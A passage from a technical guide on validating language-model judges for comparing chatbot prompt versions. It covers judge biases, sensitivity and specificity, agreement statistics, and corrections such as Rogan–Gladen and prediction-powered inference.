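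### Single scores or a choice between two

A judge can also read both versions' replies to a complaint and choose the better one. Separate scores often tie, even when the judge can tell the replies apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot responses from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of comparisons. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking for a direct choice cut ties from 60% to 4%. When the separate scores tied but the reference scores favoured one response, the direct choice matched the reference 78.5% of the time.

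A forced choice can also produce a winner where there is hardly any difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older judges gave two sets of responses average scores less than 0.4 points apart out of ten, but when they had to choose between the responses, they often changed their choices on repeated trials. Irrelevant features also affect direct choices more than scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), irrelevant features that the judge was biased toward flipped about 35% of choices but only 9% of scores given to single responses.

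*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges by presenting pairs of answers in both orders. The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave incompatible verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when one model had written both. The complaint team is in the second situation, because versions A and B use the same model with different prompts. When different graduate students judged the two orders, their verdicts were incompatible more often, on 15% and 33% of pairs respectively. Having a judge write its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair reduced its inconsistency by 16%.

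It therefore makes sense to allow ties, run every comparison in both orders, and count a win only when the two verdicts agree. With many versions, direct choice then takes many more judgments than scoring each output separately. Scoring eight prompts on 2,000 complaints takes 16,000 judgments, while comparing all 28 pairs in both orders takes 112,000.

Direct choice also doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable. If both promise a forbidden refund, one of them still wins. Pass-or-fail verdicts show how many replies are acceptable, so they are better for deciding whether to release version B. Direct choice is more useful for comparing versions on a quality like warmth, where most replies are acceptable. The team should choose one method before comparing versions, because the two can give different answers. In Feng and colleagues' study, no judge's scores for individual replies matched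 its own direct choices on more than 42% of the closely matched pairs.

### A ten-point scale or pass or fail

A score of 7 out of 10 is more informative than "pass" only if people and model judges use the scale in the same way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. The models' average ratings matched the students' best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on a scale from 0 to 10. The study did not test a pass/fail scale.

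*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared a three-level scale with a yes-or-no one. The judges' macro F1 against human markers was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart. But the rise in F1 overstates the benefit of the yes-or-no scale, because agreement is easier with fewer options. If the labels were equally common, a random guesser's score would rise by about 0.17 from the same change.

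The tests in *Autorubric* suggest the same. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations, a judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, which was pass or fail, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded qualities such as helpfulness. Its graded scores were usually within one step of the label. The comparison is suggestive at best, because only one criterion was pass or fail and factual accuracy may be easier to judge.

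In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) argues for keeping at least three grades: met, partly met and not met. Pass/fail scoring hides how far a response is from the threshold, so a reply that goes from hopeless to nearly acceptable shows no improvement. Cole is concerned with scores used to train models, where small improvements matter a great deal, but a developer revising a prompt has a milder version of the same problem.

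For the complaint team, grading each criterion pass or fail is the better default. "Did the reply answer every request?" has a clear threshold, and if the pass rate on that item falls from 90% to 80%, the developer knows what to fix, which a fall in overall quality from 7.4 to 7.1 wouldn't show. A middle grade is worth adding only if the team can describe it, for example "answers the main request but not the others".

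### Tools that look for patterns

All these methods need a criterion, but other tools read many outputs and suggest possible criteria. *VibeCheck* (2024) takes two models' responses to the same prompts, along with people's preferences between them. A language model reads the responses in batches of five and proposes qualities on which the two models differ, which the paper calls "vibes". By default, this takes three rounds with 20 samples each.

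The tool then tests the proposed qualities on responses it hasn't used yet. It measures how consistently judges apply each quality, how well the qualities reveal which model wrote a response, and how well they predict which response people prefer. It outputs a ranked list of about ten differences. The paper applies the tool to summaries, mathematical reasoning and image captions.

Such a tool might compare replies from versions A and B and show that B offers refunds more readily, which no one on the team had noticed yet. Someone would still have to decide whether that is a fault, because some differences will be improvements. The tool also can't detect a fault that both versions share equally. A fault in 2% of replies would appear about once in 60 samples, too rarely to look like a pattern.

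### What judging costs

LLM judges used to be cheap only compared with people, but some judges now cost almost nothing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares low-priced LLM judges with *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison used 5,003 items from public benchmarks and was run in September and October 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) adds prices for two other LLM judges.

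| Judge | Cost per 1,000 judgments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | about $0.01 | 77% on HealthBench items |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about $0.37 | 70% on HealthBench items |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about $4.10 | 80% on HealthBench items |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.07–0.29 | 70% on JudgeBench |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | $6.76 | 93% on JudgeBench |

Accuracy on HealthBench isn't comparable with accuracy on JudgeBench. The HealthBench figures measure agreement with the majority of doctors, while JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers to difficult questions, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time. More expensive judges were clearly more accurate on JudgeBench, but on HealthBench the cheapest judge did better than one that cost about 30 times as much. A decision model gives no reasons, however, so a developer who wants to know why a reply failed has to read the reply.

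Checking 2,000 replies from each version against three criteria takes 12,000 judgments. At these prices, that costs between $1 and $4 with Haiku and about $80 with GPT-5.6. A person who needs two minutes per reply would take 133 hours. Feng and colleagues paid less than $7 for 19,500 judgments, which took under an hour, and estimated that human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. They extrapolated the 100 days from reading speed and seem to have assumed one person working around the clock, so the work would take closer to 300 working days, or six weeks for a team of ten.

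### What 2,000 outputs add to 40

The easiest gain to calculate is a smaller random error. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so 50 times as many complaints make it about seven times narrower.

| | 40 complaints | 2,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for a pass rate of 80% | ±12 points | ±1.8 points |
| Margin for the difference between A and B on the same complaints | ±14 points | ±1.9 points |
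| Complaints about kettles, if they are a tenth of the mail | 4 | 200 |
| Margin for a pass rate of 70% on kettle complaints | too few to say | ±6 points |

A real fall of ten percentage points is hard to tell from chance on 40 complaints but clear on 2,000, provided the judge's verdicts are right. The larger set can also show where the fall comes from, since 200 kettle complaints are enough to reveal a large drop that the overall rate would mostly hide. The team should decide in advance which types of complaint to examine, because testing 20 types at the usual 5% significance level gives a 64% chance that at least one will look different even if nothing has changed, assuming the tests are independent.

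A judge can also apply the same test to every change. A developer who tries three wordings in an afternoon can score all of them on the whole log for a few dollars, whereas a person would get through a few dozen replies and might grow stricter along the way. To keep the test the same, the team has to keep the judge's prompt fixed and, where the provider allows it, name an exact version of the model. If either changes, the team should score version A again. Even an unchanged judge varies a little. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran Luna twice on 82 graded items, it gave the same verdict on 71. Over thousands of outputs, such random differences largely average out.

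### The error that doesn't shrink

A larger sample doesn't remove a judge's systematic error. Suppose the judge always misses when a reply ignores a second request, and a tenth of version B's replies have only this fault. B's true rate of acceptable replies is 70%, but the judge reports about 80%, the same as for version A. With 40 complaints, the margin of error is wide enough that the team would remain unsure whether quality had changed. With 2,000, the margin is so narrow that the team would wrongly conclude it hadn't.

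In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, teachers and other raters had marked English learners' essays on a five-point scale, and 36% of their marks were in the top two levels. Jev and the three low-priced LLM judges each put at most about 4% of their scores there. Scoring ten times as many essays would only have measured this severity more precisely.

If a judge is equally harsh on both versions, the difference between their scores may still be roughly right. The comparison can mislead when the judge overlooks a fault that one version has more often, as in the example of the ignored requests.

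Adding more judges is not a reliable remedy either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on 84 graded items where Jev was confident and wrong, 96% of the three LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's mistake. If the judges had erred independently, about half would have. Clearer instructions can also mislead. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying rubrics without using any human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

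## When can the scores of a language-model judge be trusted?

Scoring 2,000 replies from each version gives the complaint team a precise figure even if many of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Whether the team can act on it depends on which errors the judge makes and, above all, whether it makes them equally often for both versions.

### Order, length and formatting

A judge that compares two replies may favour one because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of comparisons in which each judge chose the first reply differed from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position. On this evidence, position bias has nearly disappeared in stronger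 models.

Results differ on other tasks. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), where judges compare mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. Yet Haiku 4.5's gap in *Reliability without Validity* was 4.1 points. The bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so a low figure on someone else's benchmark doesn't guarantee a low one on complaint replies.

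Running each comparison in both orders shows which verdicts depend on the order of the answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) did this with four judges on JudgeBench's difficult questions. The judges matched the reference verdict on 60–69% of pairs when the order didn't affect the winner, but on only 47–51%, about chance, when it did. Discarding the order-dependent verdicts therefore helps, but about a third of the remaining ones were still wrong.

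Length and formatting are a bigger worry for a team that is changing a prompt, because a new prompt often changes both. Soumik wrote pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer was padded to nearly three times the length of the other. In the rest, one answer was in plain prose and the other in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). An unbiased judge would rate every pair a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

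| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Every judge except GPT-4o chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average. Some preference for markdown might still be justified, because it can make a text easier to read. But if customers receive plain text, the team can strip the formatting before judging.

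The effect of length is less predictable, because some judges favour longer answers and others favour shorter ones. When one answer was a cut-off copy of the other, though, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any judge for which it gives a figure, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is probably because ordinary benchmark answers differ in many ways besides length, and padding matters most when two answers are otherwise similar. Answers produced by two versions of the same prompt will often be that similar.

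The best remedy Soumik tested was to run both orders with a prompt that required scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. The highest agreement any judge reached was 71%.

### Outputs from the judge's own model

A judge may also favour text from its own model or a related one. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that often picks its own model's answers may be correct. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using four families of older open models. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. The researchers checked whether a family's answers did better with the related judge than with the other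 three.

| Family | Support from the related judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family gained between 3 and 8 points. A more obvious method, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi not biased at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier work. A judge that can't solve a hard question may approve of any wrong answer to it, so the paper compares the judge's support for its own wrong answers with its support for those of an equally capable model.

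Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. The judge assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from its own model family, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the effect.

Yes-or-no criteria don't stop judges from favoring their own outputs, even when a program can verify the right answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as passed when the output was their own. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, this bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Hiding the model's name doesn't help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and revealing which model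 wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect.

Self-preference may still have little practical effect. *AgentLens* (2026) compared two coding agents using two judges and found that the choice of judge moved scores by about 4% of the range. Both judges preferred the same agent on average. Pleasantness, the most subjective measure, accounted for half of the self-favouring shift.

Most of this bias should cancel out for the complaint team, because versions A and B run on the same model. If the team were considering a move to another provider's model, the bias would matter, and a judge from a third provider would be safer.

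### Judges that pass almost everything

A pass-or-fail judge can be described by its *sensitivity*, the share of acceptable outputs it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of unacceptable outputs it fails. Developers looking for regressions depend heavily on specificity, which can be very low.

In *Beyond Consensus* (October 2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the feedback from five of those six took about 200 hours. Feedback was invalid if it gave a wrong suggestion or mentioned code that wasn't in the student's program.

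Most judges correctly labelled over 96% of the valid feedback, but typically under 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that recognised 96% of the valid and 25% of the invalid feedback would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than a script that labelled everything valid (92.5%).

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback. But it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, or nearly four valid items for every invalid one it caught.

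Letting the judges vote reduced the error, but they still missed most of the invalid feedback. Each judge's verdicts give an estimate of how much of a model's feedback is valid. The worst single judge's estimate was off by up to 17.6 percentage points, and a majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error to 14.8. Nearly 10% of the verdicts were unusable, mostly because the judge's response didn't fit the required format. Repairing most of them cut the largest error to 4.8 points, but the majority vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four judges object, caught 30.9%, passed 95.5% of the valid feedback and lowered the largest error to 2.8 points.

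The study covers one task, and its newest judges date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to complaint replies or to current models. Judges can also be too harsh, as Rao and Callison-Burch found with English learners' essays. The team still needs to report sensitivity and specificity separately. To estimate specificity, it needs enough bad outputs in its *calibration set*, the outputs that have both a human label and a judge's score.

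### Errors that differ between versions

A judge's pass rate mixes correct passes with missed faults:

pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the team's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and that version A's replies are acceptable 80% of the time and version B's 70%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, it passes 78% of A's replies and 72% of B's. The measured difference is six points instead of ten, but A still scores higher, and the difference would be obvious on 2,000 complaints.

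Now suppose that B writes longer replies and the judge misses more of their faults, so its specificity on B drops to 0.5.

| | Version A | Version B, same errors | Version B, longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Acceptable replies that pass | 72% | 63% | 63% |
| Unacceptable replies that pass | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Judge's pass rate | 78% | 72% | 78% |

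The judge's scores no longer show the regression. If its specificity on B fell to 0.4, it would pass 81% of B's replies, and B would look better than the other version despite being worse.

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one version to the other, its errors do less harm, though they can still make it nearly useless. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This factor is 0.6 for the team's judge. It is only 0.21 for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, which are typical of Jain and colleagues' judges, so a ten-point fall would appear as a fall of about two points.

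Arawjo gives a rating-scale example with artificial data. A new prompt makes a product's written feedback shorter and improves its quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favors longer feedback. On 60 items, the judge scores the new prompt 0.08 points lower than the old one, so the improvement looks like a failure. Checking the judge against 15 hand-scored items per version doesn't reveal the problem, because agreement between the judge and the hand scores is 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Arawjo set the length bias to almost exactly cancel the improvement, so the example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

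It is unclear how often a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one model's outputs to the next. Jain and colleagues assume that they do when estimating the quality of new models, and call this "a strong assumption". It worked well in their data, but Soumik's results on length and markdown are a reason to doubt it whenever a new prompt changes the length or formatting of the replies.

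The team can check by labelling replies from both versions and comparing the judge's error rates, but its 200 labels are too few for a reliable comparison. If it labels 100 replies per version, about 20 of A's and 30 of B's will be unacceptable, and only those count towards specificity. A drop in specificity from 0.7 to 0.5 would be statistically significant only about three times in ten, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions.

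### What agreement statistics leave out

Developers usually validate a judge by reporting how well it agrees with people. Percent agreement looks high whenever one verdict is common, as it did for the programming feedback. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, makes a judge's weakness much clearer. A judge that recognises 96% of valid and 25% of invalid feedback has 91% accuracy but a kappa of about 0.24.

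Ratings need other measures, such as correlation and quadratic-weighted kappa. *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses their ranks. A constant error affects neither, so a judge that marks every reply exactly one point too low has a correlation of 1 with the human scores. It does affect *quadratic-weighted kappa*, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

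All of these are usually calculated over the whole calibration set, and that is where they fail a team that wants to compare versions. Take the judge that missed the regression:

| | Version A | Version B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Judge's pass rate | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 78% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

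Another judge, with a specificity of 0.58 on both versions, would have the same figures in the last column, but its scores would show B five points worse than A. Combined agreement therefore doesn't distinguish a judge whose scores don't show the regression from one whose scores show about half of it.

Arawjo simulated comparisons between conditions that were truly equal, scored by judges with built-in biases. A standard significance test should raise a false alarm, reporting a difference where there is none, in 5% of such comparisons. On five-point scales, false alarms were most frequent when agreement between judge and people was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". They returned to the normal rate only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, false alarms became less frequent as kappa rose, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

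Better agreement with human scores can lead to more false findings, probably because random errors in a judge's scores lower agreement and also make any difference between conditions harder to detect, including a false one. Without those errors, a small, steady bias shows up clearly. Suppose a judge's scores match the human scores exactly, except that it adds 0.15 points to every reply from B, on a scale where scores typically vary by one point. Its correlation with the human scores is still 0.997. With 1,000 separate replies from each version, a test would wrongly show B to be better, with a p-value below 0.001.

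In the same simulations, the false alarm rate for unbiased judges stayed at 5% at every level of agreement, so high agreement isn't harmful in itself. Arawjo concludes that nobody should ever run statistics on uncorrected judge scores. That rule makes sense for published claims and close comparisons. It is probably too strict for a developer who sees the pass rate fall from 80% to 30%, since the judge's errors would have to change enormously between versions to cause that drop.

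### Six judges and 860 essays

The most instructive example, from Arawjo, uses real essays and real judges but an imaginary researcher, who wants to know whether students on a learning platform write better on some topics than on others. The researcher has 860 essays on four topics: being busy, distance learning, the impact of technology, and positive attitudes.

The essays come from ELLIPSE, a public collection of writing by American students who are learning English. Two trained raters had scored every essay, but the imaginary researcher doesn't have their scores. The average score for each of the four topics was between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5, and the differences between topics were not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

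She does almost everything that guides to LLM judges recommend. She uses a panel of six models from six providers and averages their scores. She gives each model expert-marked examples from essays on other topics. In a first check, the panel's scores correlate with human scores at 0.76. She then draws 30 essays at random from each topic, and she and a colleague score them without knowing which topic group each essay belongs to. The quadratic-weighted kappa between the panel and the two readers is 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial agreement".

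Reassured, she runs an ordinary significance test on the panel's scores for all 860 essays and gets a result that looks ready to publish but is false. The difference between topics is highly significant (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly. Essays on distance learning score 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes.

The panel scored essays on being busy 0.15 points too high on average and essays on distance learning 0.06 points too low. Errors of that size hardly affect kappa, but over 860 essays they are enough to produce a tiny p-value. Averaging six judges' scores didn't help because the judges tended to err in the same direction.

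The researcher could have avoided the mistake by using her hand-scored essays, which showed how far off the panel's scores were on each topic and how uncertain that estimate was. Arawjo used them to correct the comparison with prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's average error from the labelled sample, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). He repeated the exercise 300 times, each time choosing a different random set of essays to score by hand. The median kappa was 0.63, so the researcher would usually have felt just as reassured. The corrected test found a difference in 5% of the repeats, about what chance alone would produce.

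Arawjo chose these four topics because their human scores were so close, which made a false finding more likely. Several of the six judges were small models, and stronger ones might be less biased. The false effect was also only 0.17 points, which a product team might have ignored whatever its p-value. The usual practice is still unsound, because the researcher couldn't have learned any of this from her kappa.

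### Where judges match people, and where they don't

Part of the case for LLM judges is that human raters can be unreliable. For product teams, the alternative to a judge is usually whoever has time or people hired online, rather than a panel of attentive experts.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* found that language-model judges were better than crowdworkers at judging empathy in text conversations. Judges can also match experts on concrete criteria, as GPT-4.1 did on HealthBench. In Feng and colleagues' study, they were more consistent than graduate students, even though the students spent 7 to 10 minutes on each comparison. But a judge can be consistently wrong, so consistency is a reason to trust it only after someone has checked its accuracy.

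Judging research plans is much harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. A model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The test uses 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite in 60% of pairs. Most of the others were close to the 50% that guessing would give. The estimate for human experts is 77%.

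The human estimate is indirect because, for many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, and Baig and colleagues had to compare scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. This is too uncertain to rank the models, but the gap between most of them and the experts is still clear.

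Strong performance on other tasks did not make a model a reliable judge. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

Baig and colleagues found the causes of some of the errors. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric warned against this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A judge often needs context, as the kettle reply showed, but if human readers are supposed to ignore something, it may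 be better to leave it out of the judge's prompt.

A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used little computation and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did improve with more effort, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. It's unclear how much either side would gain from a day's work.

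Judging replies to complaints is much more like grading with HealthBench's checklists than like judging research taste, because a judge can check in the text whether a reply answers every request. Whether the reply will keep the customer is a forecast, so a judge's verdict on it deserves much less trust.

### When the human labels disagree

Validating a judge means comparing its scores with human labels, which is difficult when people disagree on the labels. The TASTE researchers initially agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in twos and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised judgment, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

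Some of the original disagreement came from misreading, so discussion would help a complaint team too. Dropping the doubtful cases is riskier because, if the managers discard every reply they disagree about, the judge's measured accuracy applies only to undisputed replies, while the log of 2,000 complaints contains many disputable ones.

The *alternative annotator test*, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, uses the disagreement among human annotators as the standard for the judge. Suppose three managers label replies for excessive apology. The team leaves out each manager in turn and checks whether the judge matches the other two at least as well as the absent manager does. The judge passes if, with a small allowance for being cheaper, it does at least as well as the absent manager in at least half of these comparisons. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement with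 a majority vote. But the test becomes easier the more the managers disagree, and a judge can pass it while making different errors on A and B.

Guerdan and colleagues object to forcing each rater to give a single verdict when more than one is reasonable. They would let a manager mark a borderline apology as both "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so that the judge isn't penalised for choosing either. Otherwise a team may select the judge whose verdicts best match the guesses people make when forced to choose. The approach suits tone and helpfulness. For a refund deadline, accepting both verdicts would count a wrong one as correct, so the team should look up the rule instead.

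Neither method can replace a policy decision when the managers simply want different things from an apology.

### Judges tuned on their own test

Few judge prompts work well at first. A developer compares the judge's verdicts with human labels, sees that the judge overlooks the second request in a message, adds a sentence about this to the prompt and tries again. This is a sensible way to improve a judge, but the developer can no longer use the same labels to measure how good the judge is.

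Suppose a developer tests ten judge prompts on the same 40 labelled replies, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 89% on those replies. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but the bias is always upward.

Arawjo counts even informal adjustments, such as glancing at the disagreements and changing a few words, as tuning. Adjusting settings also counts. For example, Jain and colleagues set their veto threshold at four objections because that number worked best on their labelled data, and they acknowledge that the choice depended on those labels.

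The remedy is to split the labels at random before looking at them, for instance into 60 for tuning and 140 for checking. This is hard for a team with only 200 labels, which will be tempted to reuse the 140 after a disappointing result. If it does, it needs new labels for the next check.

### When the model behind the judge changes

Validating a judge means validating a particular model with a particular prompt and settings. Providers retire models and release new ones, and a newer model is often not a better judge. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a larger position bias than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.8 points against 0.2), and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a much larger one (12.5). Newer models also did not consistently do better in Jain and colleagues' study. Fable 5's results on research proposals suggest that lowering the effort setting can matter as much as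 changing the model.

A team that changes its judge can reuse its human labels as long as its criteria stay the same. It can run each new version of the judge on the replies it has already labelled and recalculate sensitivity and specificity, which takes a few hundred judgments. If someone tuned the old judge's prompt on some of those labels, only the remaining labels provide a valid test of the new judge.

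## How far can a small hand-labelled set correct a large machine-scored one?

If the complaint team knows how often its judge errs, it can estimate what the score would have been without those errors. Suppose the judge scores version A's replies to all 2,000 logged complaints, and a reader labels 200 of those replies, chosen at random. The reader's labels are unbiased, but the judge's biased verdicts cover ten times as many replies. Several formulas combine the two, and they differ a great deal in how much they improve the estimate.

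As before, 80% of A's replies are truly acceptable, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The team doesn't know these figures and has to estimate them.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

Medical tests have a similar problem. They miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones, so the share of positive tests differs from the share of sick people. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

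Write θ for the true rate of acceptable replies, q1 for sensitivity and q0 for specificity. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the judge's pass rate becomes

p = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0)

For this judge, p equals the true rate only when that rate is 75%, where the two kinds of error cancel. It understates quality at higher true rates and overstates it at lower ones.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

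θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With version A's pass rate of 78%, the estimate is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 80%. The formula only makes sense if q0 + q1 is greater than 1, meaning that the judge does better than chance.

In practice, p, q0 and q1 are all estimates, and each adds uncertainty. If the judge scores N replies, and the labelled set contains m1 acceptable and m0 unacceptable ones, the variance is approximately

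[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The team's 200 labels should include about 160 acceptable replies and 40 unacceptable ones. The three terms in the square brackets are then 0.00009, 0.00021 and 0.00036. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of about 0.0018, and so a 95% margin of error of ±8.4 points. Most of that variance comes from the small number of labels, so machine-scoring an unlimited number of replies would only reduce the margin to ±7.8 points.

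Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of 21 true pass rates. Their corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the judge's raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

The corrected interval reflects the estimate's uncertainty, but it is wide. If the team ignored the judge's verdicts and reported that 160 of 200 labelled replies were acceptable, the margin would be ±5.5 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a wider interval from the same labels because it uses them only to measure the judge's errors, even though a random sample of labels already provides an estimate of the true rate.

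Lee and colleagues also worked out when their estimate is more precise than the labels alone. In the most favourable case, when half of the outputs are acceptable, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both to meet this condition. When 80% are acceptable, it needs about 89%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

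### Adding the average gap

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is simpler and doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for science, where a machine-learning system can make many predictions but researchers have few real measurements. PPI gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the system makes its predictions.

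PPI takes the judge's average score on the large set and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the labelled set:

estimate = judge's pass rate + (share acceptable − judge's pass rate, both on the labelled replies)

Suppose the 200 labels come out like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable** | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| **Unacceptable** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
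| **Total** | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The reader accepts 80% of these replies and the judge passes 78%, so the judge's pass rate is two points too low. If the judge passes 75% of the other 1,800 replies, the PPI estimate of the true rate is 77%.

The team doesn't have to find out why the judge's scores were too low. The judge may penalise short replies or misread the refund rules, and the correction works either way. This is an advantage over methods that target a specific bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines a method that estimates how much a judge rewards length and removes that effect. It found that the method helped where length was irrelevant to quality but made results worse on a set of machine-written summaries, where people did give longer ones higher scores (a correlation of 0.79). PPI avoids that mistake because the labels show whether the judge's preference is an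 error.

For version A, plain PPI is still no more precise than the labels alone. Both give a margin of error of ±5.5 points, because the judge disagrees with the reader so often that the average difference between their scores is about as hard to estimate as the true rate.

### Giving the judge the right weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

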